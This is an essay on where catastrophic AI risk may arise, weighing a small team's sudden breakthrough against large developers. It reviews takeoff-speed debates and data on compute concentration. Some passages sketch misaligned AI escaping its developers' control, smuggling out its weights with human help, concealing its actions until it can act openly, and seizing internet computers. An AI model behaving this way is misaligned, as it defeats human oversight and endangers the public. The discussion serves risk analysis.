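# Catastrophic AI risk from large companies and governments compared with risk from a small group's sudden breakthrough

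## What are the two pathways, and what separates them?

People who study AI risk have disagreed for about two decades over where a catastrophe would begin. Some expect it to come from a small team that makes a sudden breakthrough, and others from the companies and governments that have most of the money, chips and users. Both groups use "catastrophe" to mean an event with devastating consequences for vast numbers of people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the worst kind as existential, meaning that humanity never recovers because it has gone extinct or lives on in a permanent dystopia.

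In the typical story of the small-team pathway, a dozen people work with a few computer chips, perhaps no more than a keen gamer owns. Their system looks unimpressive, and hardly anyone else has heard of it. Then they find the right method, and within weeks the system becomes superintelligent, meaning that it far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The rest of the world has made no preparations. Such stories were common ten or twenty years ago, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who retells this one in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), still expects something close to it.

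In the large-company pathway, a handful of firms develop AI in public view. They fill data centers with chips, announce one model after another, and sell the models to governments and the public. More than a billion people already use them. Any catastrophe would occur within well-known organizations and might take years to unfold.

### The basic terms

Compute is the computing power used to train, test or run AI. Researchers count it in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips carry out. In this comparison, a small group has at most tens of people and far less compute than the leading companies. A large developer is a company or government project with the money and data centers to train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

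Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how long it would last, and they label the durations differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, the moderate one months or years, and the slow one decades or centuries. Other writers also call a takeoff of several months fast. It makes sense to count anything from days to months as fast, since the practical question is whether outsiders have time to react.

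The argument for expecting such speed goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that people would never have to invent anything else after building the first such machine, as long as it was docile and would explain to them how to control it. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* includes this condition, but later quotations often omit it.

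Good wanted the machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it. He thought someone would probably build it within the twentieth century, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. His argument does not depend on a small team building it.

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research. Whether this leads to the explosion that Good considered unquestionable depends on how much each round yields. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrated this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. In Chicago k was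 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch it for 28 minutes and shut it down. Without the small share of neutrons that arrived late, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

For AI, k is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces. If k stays well below 1, the explosion dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth. If it is far above 1 and the rounds are short, the explosion happens as Good predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects the explosion, uses the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence, and nobody has measured k for AI the way Fermi could for uranium. The speed also depends on the delay between rounds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes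 about three months, so a loop that requires full training runs can't finish in an afternoon, though adjusting an existing model is much faster.

Bostrom expressed the same idea as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power, the numerator of the fraction, is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance, the denominator, is how hard the system is to improve. The fraction can rise sharply because millions of AI researchers add to the effort, or because someone finds a method that makes further progress easy. The second possibility is why Byrnes thinks a takeoff could be sharp with no self-improvement at all. A company with enormous data centers is well placed to increase the effort, while a small team has little effort to add and would have to find the easy method.

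People fear a fast takeoff because it could give whoever leads in AI a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals together. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States came close to this in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another reader doubted it, pointing out that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry. Grace thought the example was plausible for the country, but that any small group involved would have had a hard time dominating the world that way.

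The AI itself could also hold such an advantage. This is the worry about misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### Size and speed are separate questions

Accounts of the two pathways usually link how suddenly AI advances with how many projects share in the advance. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) wrote down a comparison he had heard several times, between a single project whose AI improves explosively on its own and wins a decisive strategic advantage, and something like the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth spread over many projects. The 2008 blog debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), also linked the question of a sudden rise to whether a small team could take over the world.

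A sudden breakthrough need not come from a small group. Yudkowsky sketched an extremely local takeoff and an extremely global one, but warned that they differ along many dimensions that might "fail to be correlated", such as how many projects there are, whether they publish their research, and how easily one AI can use another's improvements. He did see a strong link between a fast takeoff and a single winner, because if a discovery led to superintelligence five seconds later, no rival would happen to make the same discovery within those five seconds. But that winner could be a group of ten people or an organization with a hundred thousand employees.

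Speed is also different from suddenness. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume that AI ability won't jump far without a matching rise in compute and research effort, but they set no limit on how quickly that rise could happen in calendar time. Once AI does the research, the effort can rise steeply, so a takeoff could pass through every intermediate step and still be over in months.

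Taking the size of the builder and the speed of the rise separately gives four combinations:

| | Fast: days to months | Slow: years or decades |
|---|---|---|
| **Small group** | A dozen people find a new method, and their system outruns everyone within weeks | Many groups copy, on modest hardware, what the leaders could do some years earlier |
| **Large developer** | AI takes over the research inside a leading company and races ahead in its data centers | Companies and governments hand work and decisions to AI until people no longer steer society |

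Slow copying by small groups gets the least attention in the old debate. In Yudkowsky's global takeoff, laggards catch up because they can easily import knowledge that others have already produced, much as China's economy was then growing about 8% a year while Australia's grew 3%. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, reduce the work further. The concern is that an ability a few leaders guard today could be available to thousands of people a few years later, even though no copier leaps ahead of anyone.

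The old contrast leaves out a fast takeoff inside a large developer. Davidson and colleagues' central example is a leading AI company that fully automates its own research and engineering, so that AI systems improve the algorithms used to build better ones. This is Good's loop, and it starts with all the chips the company already owns.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the slow pathway, which involves large organizations. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work and thought. As AI replaces both, people lose influence bit by bit, without a sudden jump in AI ability or a coordinated grab for power by AI systems. The loss of control is slow, but AI progress need not be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI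 as an assumption they share.

*AI-enabled coups*, by the research organization Forethought, describes how a "small group" of frontier AI project leaders, heads of state or military officials could seize power. Although few in number, these people have a large developer's resources behind them, so their coups belong in the lower row of the table.

### Who or what does the harm?

A developer's size and speed don't determine where the damage comes from. Suppose AI takes over the research at a leading company and makes rapid progress within three months. The AI may turn out to be misaligned and escape its developers' control. Or it may obey perfectly, and the chief executive may use it to take over the country. Or nobody may intend any harm, but the company may have skipped its safety tests because a rival was two weeks behind, and the rival may have skipped its own tests too.

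*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks in much this way, into misuse by people, misalignment of the AI, and systemic effects that emerge from many interacting parts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* divides them differently, with a separate heading for accidents inside organizations. It treats the AI race as a source of danger because competition can push developers into unsafe choices that benefit none of them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists many earlier classifications, including one that separates decisive from accumulative catastrophes and another that sorts risks by whether a human, an AI, many agents or nobody is acting.

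Shah and colleagues call a harm structural if it comes from the dynamics among many people, organizations or AI systems, and if changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. Harm from undirected competition, as in Kulveit's scenario, clearly fits this definition, but harm caused by a single reckless company in an otherwise careful industry does not.

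Their definition of misuse is narrower than the everyday word. It covers a user who instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent, but not a developer who turns its own system on the public, because the developer intends that harm. This is a serious gap for a comparison that has large companies and governments on one side, so it is better to speak of harm by the people who command the AI, whether they built, bought or stole it.

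A single incident can also fall into more than one category. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its trained parameters. An AI race could have made that more likely by leaving the company's security team too little time.

### Why the answers matter

The two pathways differ in whom a regulator would need to watch. If dangerous systems need vast data centers, a regulator could list the builders on a single page. If a few chips are enough, such a list would be impractical. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train a superintelligence, and that knowing the location of every giant data center would help only a little.

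The pathways also differ in how much time they leave to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an explosion would create problems far faster than human institutions can handle them, leaving no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Some remedies, such as agreements to share power afterward, are feasible only if people agree to them beforehand. A slow pathway leaves years for elections, court cases and treaties, but people may not use those years well. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who don't keep humans involved to outcompete those who do, while the companies that profit from replacing people use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

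The appropriate safeguards depend largely on who causes the harm. To stop people from misusing a model, Shah and colleagues would secure its parameters, restrict access to its dangerous abilities and monitor its use. To guard against a misaligned model, they would improve oversight during training and, in case that fails, limit the system's access as if it were an untrusted insider. These measures help only indirectly when the harm comes from competition, which Shah and colleagues leave outside their plan. Addressing that harm requires new norms or institutions, which a single developer can hardly create alone.

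The kind of takeoff also affects who can enforce rules. Davidson and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If it also needed better chips, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would control part of the supply chain, giving their governments bargaining power. A small group with a new method and a few ordinary chips would need none of these suppliers, and its only safeguards would be those its members chose.

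## Why did early theorists expect a small project to take off alone?

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky traded blog posts about whether a single AI project could improve its system fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. They debated the question again in front of an audience in 2011, and Yudkowsky restated his side in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* in 2013.

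Yudkowsky used the word "foom" for an AI's rise, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, to the point where it could quickly produce technology that would take people decades. He added that his argument would hold equally well if the rise took two years. In 2011 he used a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement", to describe the builders he pictured. In his scenario, a programming team much like the small general-AI projects of the time finds some deep insights, adds them to what others have published, and works in its basement until the AI can reprogram itself.

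### Yudkowsky's case for the basement

The argument starts from the claim that insight matters more than resources. Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a wide range of problems far easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. He thought that intelligence depended mostly on a few such insights, partly because the human genome is so small. It holds about 750 megabytes of data, at least 90% of which he considered junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to specify the whole body, so he reasoned that the brain's design must be fairly compact. In 2011 he guessed that AI researchers were missing about ten of these insights.

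He worried much less about hardware. Neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran two billion steps a second. He suspected that a well-designed mind running on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996, could match a person. If so, a small team would have everything essential that a giant company had.

Yudkowsky's favorite evidence was human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA, by his figure, and have nearly all the same brain areas. Our brains are only three or four times as large, and the roughly five million years since the two lines split left little time for complex new machinery to evolve. Yet only humans build nuclear reactors or take part in the economy. Yudkowsky concluded that a modest change in design can bring an enormous change in ability. He also concluded that better brain designs had not become much harder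 to find as evolution approached human intelligence. Because human thinking has so many flaws, he saw no reason for the difficulty to begin exactly at the human level. Hanson didn't see how the flaws supported that last point, since he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

People have improved their tools, knowledge and methods of discovery, but always with the same kind of brain. An AI could improve the brain itself, and each improvement could help it make the next. Suppose its programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. If it finds one, it can replace the method it was using to think about the problem, and then think better about the next problem.

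Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. Suppose a $100 bond pays $10 a year. After thirty years, an owner who spends the interest has received $300, while one who uses it to buy more bonds at the same rate has gained about $1,645. The first owner's total follows y = mt, where m is the yearly payment and t is the number of years. The second owner's total grows exponentially because its rate of growth is proportional to the total so far (dy/dt = my, where m is now the interest rate).

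Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to improve along a smooth curve. Human brains had stayed the same and still produced roughly exponential progress, so he argued that once AI began improving the intelligence behind that progress, progress should either stop or accelerate explosively. It stops, for example, when a program that optimizes other programs optimizes itself once, runs perhaps 50% faster, and can't improve further. Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, also improved some of its own rules of thumb and then stalled. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely.

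Yudkowsky used the nuclear chain reaction to illustrate how narrow the border is between a process that fades and one that grows, since adding more uranium can be enough to cross it. He also imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already thought of. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would become five, and every later improvement would run on the larger machine.

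His 2013 paper used this to argue against people who expected steady trends to continue. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his later debates, reproduces the paper's example. Computer chips had been doubling in density about every year and a half. If researchers thought a million times faster than people, a year of thought would take them 31 seconds, and dividing the doubling time by a million would give 47 seconds. The next doubling would take much longer than that, because factories and experiments wouldn't speed up just because the researchers did, but it would hardly still take a year and a half.

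Economists have since tried to measure the strength of such a loop. Shah and colleagues describe a ratio called the returns to research, r = λ/β, where λ is how much extra progress comes from extra research effort and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, so that effort grows in step with the AI's own efficiency, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. The evidence on software is compatible with accelerating growth but inconclusive.

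Rivals could still keep up with the leading project if they could copy each improvement, so Yudkowsky's third step was to argue that copying would be difficult. AI projects in 2008 used incompatible designs, and nobody could buy a piece of learned knowledge and plug it into a different system. He thought that even two copies of the same program, after learning about apples separately, would in effect hold their thoughts in different languages. He therefore expected an improvement to help the system that made it at once, but to help other AI systems hardly at all and human brains, which nobody can edit, even less.

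In this argument, feedback would make the rise fast and the barriers to copying would leave a single winner, but only the claim about insight and cheap hardware implies that the winner would be a small project.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to build a set of tools that improve one another, keep the best improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

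The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that help people build better tools. In 1968 his team publicly demonstrated a computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen the future of computing more clearly than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on this kind of loop. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson didn't think a few more key insights would have saved the project, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users.

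Hanson thought minds were like cities. New York is valuable because millions of people and businesses have adapted to one another there, so even someone with a brilliant theory of cities couldn't build a far better New York in the desert. Similarly, he thought a mind gets most of its power from accumulated knowledge, habits and strategies, and much less from its basic architecture. He therefore expected an AI built in a basement to start far behind everyone else, with no quick way to catch up.

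Hanson counted three events that raised the world's growth rate a hundredfold or more: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. With farming, perhaps half the change came from farmers spreading out and half from neighbors who copied them and intermarried. Industry gave Britain and northern Europe a lead, but they still needed trading partners, and others copied them. The innovators' advantage shrank with each event, and Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily.

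Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more of this than their conclusions suggest. Hanson listed fifteen factors that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest, such as leaks, shared standards, and how much one win helps with the next. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added "recursivity", which is how quickly a competitor can use its output as an input to its next round. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and saw no reason why AIs would build on their own wins more than people with good tools do.

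Hanson also questioned how much growth the claim required. He estimated that an AI going from unimportant to world-conquering would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, within roughly a week. Yudkowsky answered that this wasn't his timetable. He expected some years of human work to bring the AI to the critical point, and then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it could build molecular machines. Hanson still found the mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that anyone can derive an explosion from two things that speed each other up, but that real economies have dozens of interacting factors, some of which slow the others down, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth.

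The underlying disagreement was about evidence. Hanson wanted to use only concepts that had already worked on cases people could check. Yudkowsky asked how anyone using that method could have foreseen the arrival of humans from what was known beforehand. Hanson conceded that such an observer might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. That is a weakness in his method, since the debate was about an unprecedented event, but it doesn't make Yudkowsky's alternative reliable. Hanson did give the basement scenario a small chance, and he said somebody ought to work on it.

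### Bostrom's formula in numbers

Bostrom's formula, in which the rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance, shows how either Yudkowsky or Hanson could be right. Suppose, in invented units, that a project has 100 units of research effort and a recalcitrance of 50, so its system improves by 2 points a month. A large company could raise the rate to 200 by using AI researchers worth 10,000 units. A small team could reach the same rate with its original 100 units if it found a method that cut recalcitrance from 50 to 0.5. Yudkowsky's few missing insights would be methods of this kind, and Hanson doubted that they existed.

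The outcome depends on how effort and recalcitrance change as the system improves. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, works through two simple cases. In the first, the system does its own research, so effort doubles whenever its intelligence does. If effort goes from 10 to 20 to 40 while recalcitrance stays at 5, the rate of improvement goes from 2 to 4 to 8, and growth is exponential. In the second, recalcitrance doubles too, from 5 to 10 to 20, so the rate stays at 2 and there is no explosion. The critique presents the second case as a possibility Bostrom overlooked, not as a refutation, and the formula doesn't determine which case describes AI.

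### Christiano's case for continuous progress

By 2018 the main defender of gradual change was Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In his post *Takeoff Speeds* he accepted that AI would eventually improve AI and that growth would become explosive. But he argued that an AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before a great one, and that the mediocre one would already be worth a lot of money and change the world noticeably.

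World output now doubles about every 25 years. To make this view testable, Christiano predicted that output would finish doubling over a four-year period before the first one-year doubling began. Annual growth would rise from about 3% to near 19% for several years before it reached 100%. That would still be an upheaval within a few years, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

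If this prediction is right, somewhat weaker AI will already be very profitable in the years before more powerful AI arrives. Large companies will be building and improving it, and a dozen people would have to overtake them all. By 2022 Christiano expected the most powerful systems to come from large laboratories with compute budgets of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. He thought a new idea might cut the compute needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten, but not a hundred.

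Human evolution seemed to count against his view, but he didn't think it settled the question. Natural selection wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unmade for a long time. AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities, so if a simple change made their product ten times better, they would probably have made it already.

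When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the post in September 2021, Yudkowsky rejected its whole picture. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, with no boom in between. He granted that there is always some precursor, but argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical, and it produced little power. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their airplane, but those prototypes were not airplanes that flew 80% more slowly.

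He gave two further reasons why growth figures might show no warning. Regulators can hold up useful products for years, so AI could design a vaccine in an hour without anyone getting it much sooner. And an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to wait until it can hide everything before acting, so a steady improvement in concealment would produce a sudden change in behavior. He accepted that AI developers, unlike natural selection, aim for general ability. But natural selection had still produced it with a small addition to the chimpanzee design, and he concluded that such shortcuts exist.

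Christiano's reply about evolution seems better to me, since a shortcut is much less likely to go unnoticed when thousands of well-paid people are looking for it. Yudkowsky's objection to the test is harder to answer. Neither doubling has happened yet, and in the world he describes the result would come too late to use. The test also doesn't show who is ahead, because a single company could produce both doublings.

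### How often does technology jump?

Both men relied on favorite examples, but Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on a search for sudden jumps across 37 or 38 technological trends (the post gives both figures). The team measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly delivered more than a hundred years of progress at once, and another five clearly delivered between ten and a hundred. A further 48 seemed to depart from their trend by at least ten years, but the data were too patchy to be sure. Because one event can affect several trends, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the project's main page, lists 88 jumps from these 63 events, 39 of them large.

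About 32% of the trends contained at least one of the large, clear jumps. That is at best an upper limit for technology in general, since the team picked trends that looked likely to have them. These jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress measured. They were more common in features such as ship size than in measures of how well a technology did its main job. This fits Christiano's idea that abrupt gains occur where people weren't trying hardest, though Grace left that question open. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, were fairly smooth.

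Nuclear weapons are on the list, as Yudkowsky would expect. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the strength of TNT by weight to twice its strength, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. But they came from a government project that cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and they weren't clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The first intercontinental missile and the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War, were also state projects, so a sudden jump doesn't imply that a small team made it.

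The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic is closer to the basement story. In 1919 two men in a modified bomber made the crossing about four times faster than the best liner. Airplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole distance. People could have predicted this jump by following the range of airplanes, but not by following only ocean crossings. Similarly, an AI ability might improve steadily with no visible effect until it is good enough to do a whole job unaided.

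### How the old predictions have fared

The debaters also made forecasts that could be tested much sooner. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* collects these and checks them against roughly the next fifteen years. Some of these forecasts concern Cyc, Lenat's attempt to build AI by entering a vast number of facts by hand, and brain emulations, which are scanned human brains run on a computer.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Result |
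|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
| Will AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky looks right |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Mostly Hanson, but people dispute it |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Very little | A great deal | Hanson was right |
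| Do algorithms matter far more than compute? | Yes | No | Hanson was right |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Not much | Yes | Mixed |
| Will progress come from a few large insights? | Yes, about ten | No, from many small ones | Leans toward Hanson |

Overall, Hanson did a little better, though a reader who gives Cyc a lot of weight could call it a tie. The result is mixed because of two very different systems. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games, which Yudkowsky took as strong support for his view. But language models, which are much more general, learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

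Some readers objected to the score on sharing. One wrote that two language models can't simply exchange what they have learned, and that developers mostly train new systems without reusing the old ones. That seems true, and it means AIs don't trade knowledge with one another as Hanson pictured. But methods do spread, and that is what matters for whether rivals can catch up. Most leading systems came to use the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement to it in one project could help nearly all the others.

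Underestimating compute was the more serious error in the case for a small project taking off alone. Someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would not have expected the compute behind leading models to double every six months from 2012 to 2020, or most of the gains to depend on it. A reader pointed out in his defense that newer models sometimes match models ten times their size with a tenth of the training compute, so methods clearly matter too. But the teams that find these more efficient methods can also apply them to far more hardware than a desktop computer has.

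In September 2021, Yudkowsky acknowledged that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. He took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his argument requires. That's a fair point about speed, but the way deep learning advanced counts against the mechanism he proposed, in which a small project's AI rewrites itself. In 2008 he had described a different path, on which programmers push an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it remains unable to improve itself. He thought this unlikely and said that if it happened, it would count against him to some degree. Language models came much closer to this path than to the one he expected.

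He also said that programmers should not be able to smoothly improve an AI past the level of a very smart human without setting off an intelligence explosion. This forecast is still unsettled, partly because AI now does some of the research. Researchers have also broadened the term "recursive self-improvement". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it both to an AI that edits its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system, and includes loops that merely speed up progress or fizzle out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiplied the strengths of the links in each loop. Their rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, but that they are getting stronger.

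So the feedback at the center of Yudkowsky's argument remains possible. Hanson's account of how AI progress accumulates and spreads has held up well, but it can't rule out that feedback, and it gets weaker if companies stop publishing their methods. The reasoning that put the takeoff in a basement has mostly failed, because it relied on cheap hardware and on improvements that rivals couldn't use. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky expected AI to be mostly about algorithms, but he already couldn't rule out that some large agency would develop it on huge amounts of hardware from the beginning.

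## How much does the most capable AI depend on resources only large organizations have?

The hardware behind leading AI did become huge, and a few companies own most of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and spending, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned roughly a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about five million H100s, a widely used Nvidia data-center chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

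OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide margins of error, and DeepMind could have used anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

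A team of ten people might have eight H100 chips, about as many as fit in one AI server. OpenAI had some 200,000 times as much computing power. About half of that served customers, which left its researchers with about 100,000 times as much as the team. The gap is growing quickly, since OpenAI's computing power rose about seventeenfold in two years.

Even some very large organizations are far behind in computing capacity. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site by this measure, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of that capacity.

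### What a leading model costs

Anyone with enough money can rent chips, so the practical barrier is cost. Using Epoch AI's data, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That is slower growth than the 3.5-fold a year that Epoch AI itself reports, perhaps because developers seldom disclose what their newest runs cost.

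The final training run is also a small part of the expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models.

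Spending has risen a lot since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that includes running its models for customers. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip.

The leaders spend these sums, but they may not need to. A wasteful company could pay billions for something a clever team could do for thousands. To find out how much spending is necessary, researchers have to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods.

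### Why compute decides the top scores but not the lower ones

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attempted this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, after correcting for lucky guesses. They fitted an equation of this form:

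log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + company + model

The log-odds of a score y is ln(y / (1 − y)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The period term captures methods the whole field has learned by a given date, the company term captures a developer's own techniques (the "secret sauce" of the title), and the model term captures whatever remains. The coefficient of 0.79 means ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

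At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%, a rise of about 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which by itself accounts for a rise of 2.9. Better shared methods added 0.7 and company techniques added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's rather inefficient use of compute subtracted 1.3.

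The same equation gives very different results for a fixed, much lower score of 15%. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 FLOP for a Google model to 10^21.4 for an Nvidia model. Using less compute lowered the Nvidia model's score by 1.4 in log-odds, but shared methods raised it by 0.7 and company techniques by 0.8, so it scored slightly higher than Google's. When small developers are included, the compute needed fell nearly 8,000-fold.

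Both results can be true because a developer can use a better method either to get the old score for less money or to get a higher score by spending as much as before, or far more. The leaders did the second. A small team could use the same methods to reach an old score cheaply, but it couldn't match a rival that had those methods and thousands of times the compute.

Some of the numbers behind the frontier result are uncertain. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which looks too high. At $2 an hour per H100, the $500 million that OpenAI spent on all its final runs in 2024 would buy only about a tenth of that compute, even if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. But a tenfold error would take only about 0.8 off the 2.9 points that compute contributed, leaving it well ahead of the other terms. Compute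 also dominated when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates.

The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because training compute doesn't include the compute they use for each answer. When the researchers added ten of these models, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Reasoning models have become much more important since the data ended, so the 80 to 90% figure is best read as describing an earlier generation of models.

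The 50-fold fall may also understate how much compute small builders need. The study counts help from a "teacher", a larger model that helps train a smaller one, as part of a company's technique. It calculates compute from the smaller model's size and training data, so it leaves out the compute used for the teacher.

### Inventing a method takes much less hardware

Inventing the methods behind the best model is a separate job from training it, and can take surprisingly little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of their time. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, used the original paper for each innovation to estimate the total operations in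 its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

About half of the innovations would have been possible on eight H100s or fewer. By a separate measure, about half used no more total operations than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The transformer design took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, counting every model in the original paper, which a single H100 at full speed could do in eleven hours. Some other methods needed little calculation but many chips. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training over a large cluster, required hardware as fast as about 50 H100s because its inventors had to test it on a cluster.

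This is the best evidence for the small-team view, but it probably understates how much hardware the research needed. Published papers mostly describe experiments that worked, so Barnett couldn't count the failures or the early exploration. He also left out the earlier research each method built on and later work that confirmed a method on bigger models. The catalog has nothing from closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, whose secret methods may have needed far more hardware. It covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

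There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to limit how many they use. Some of them could have made the same discovery with fewer.

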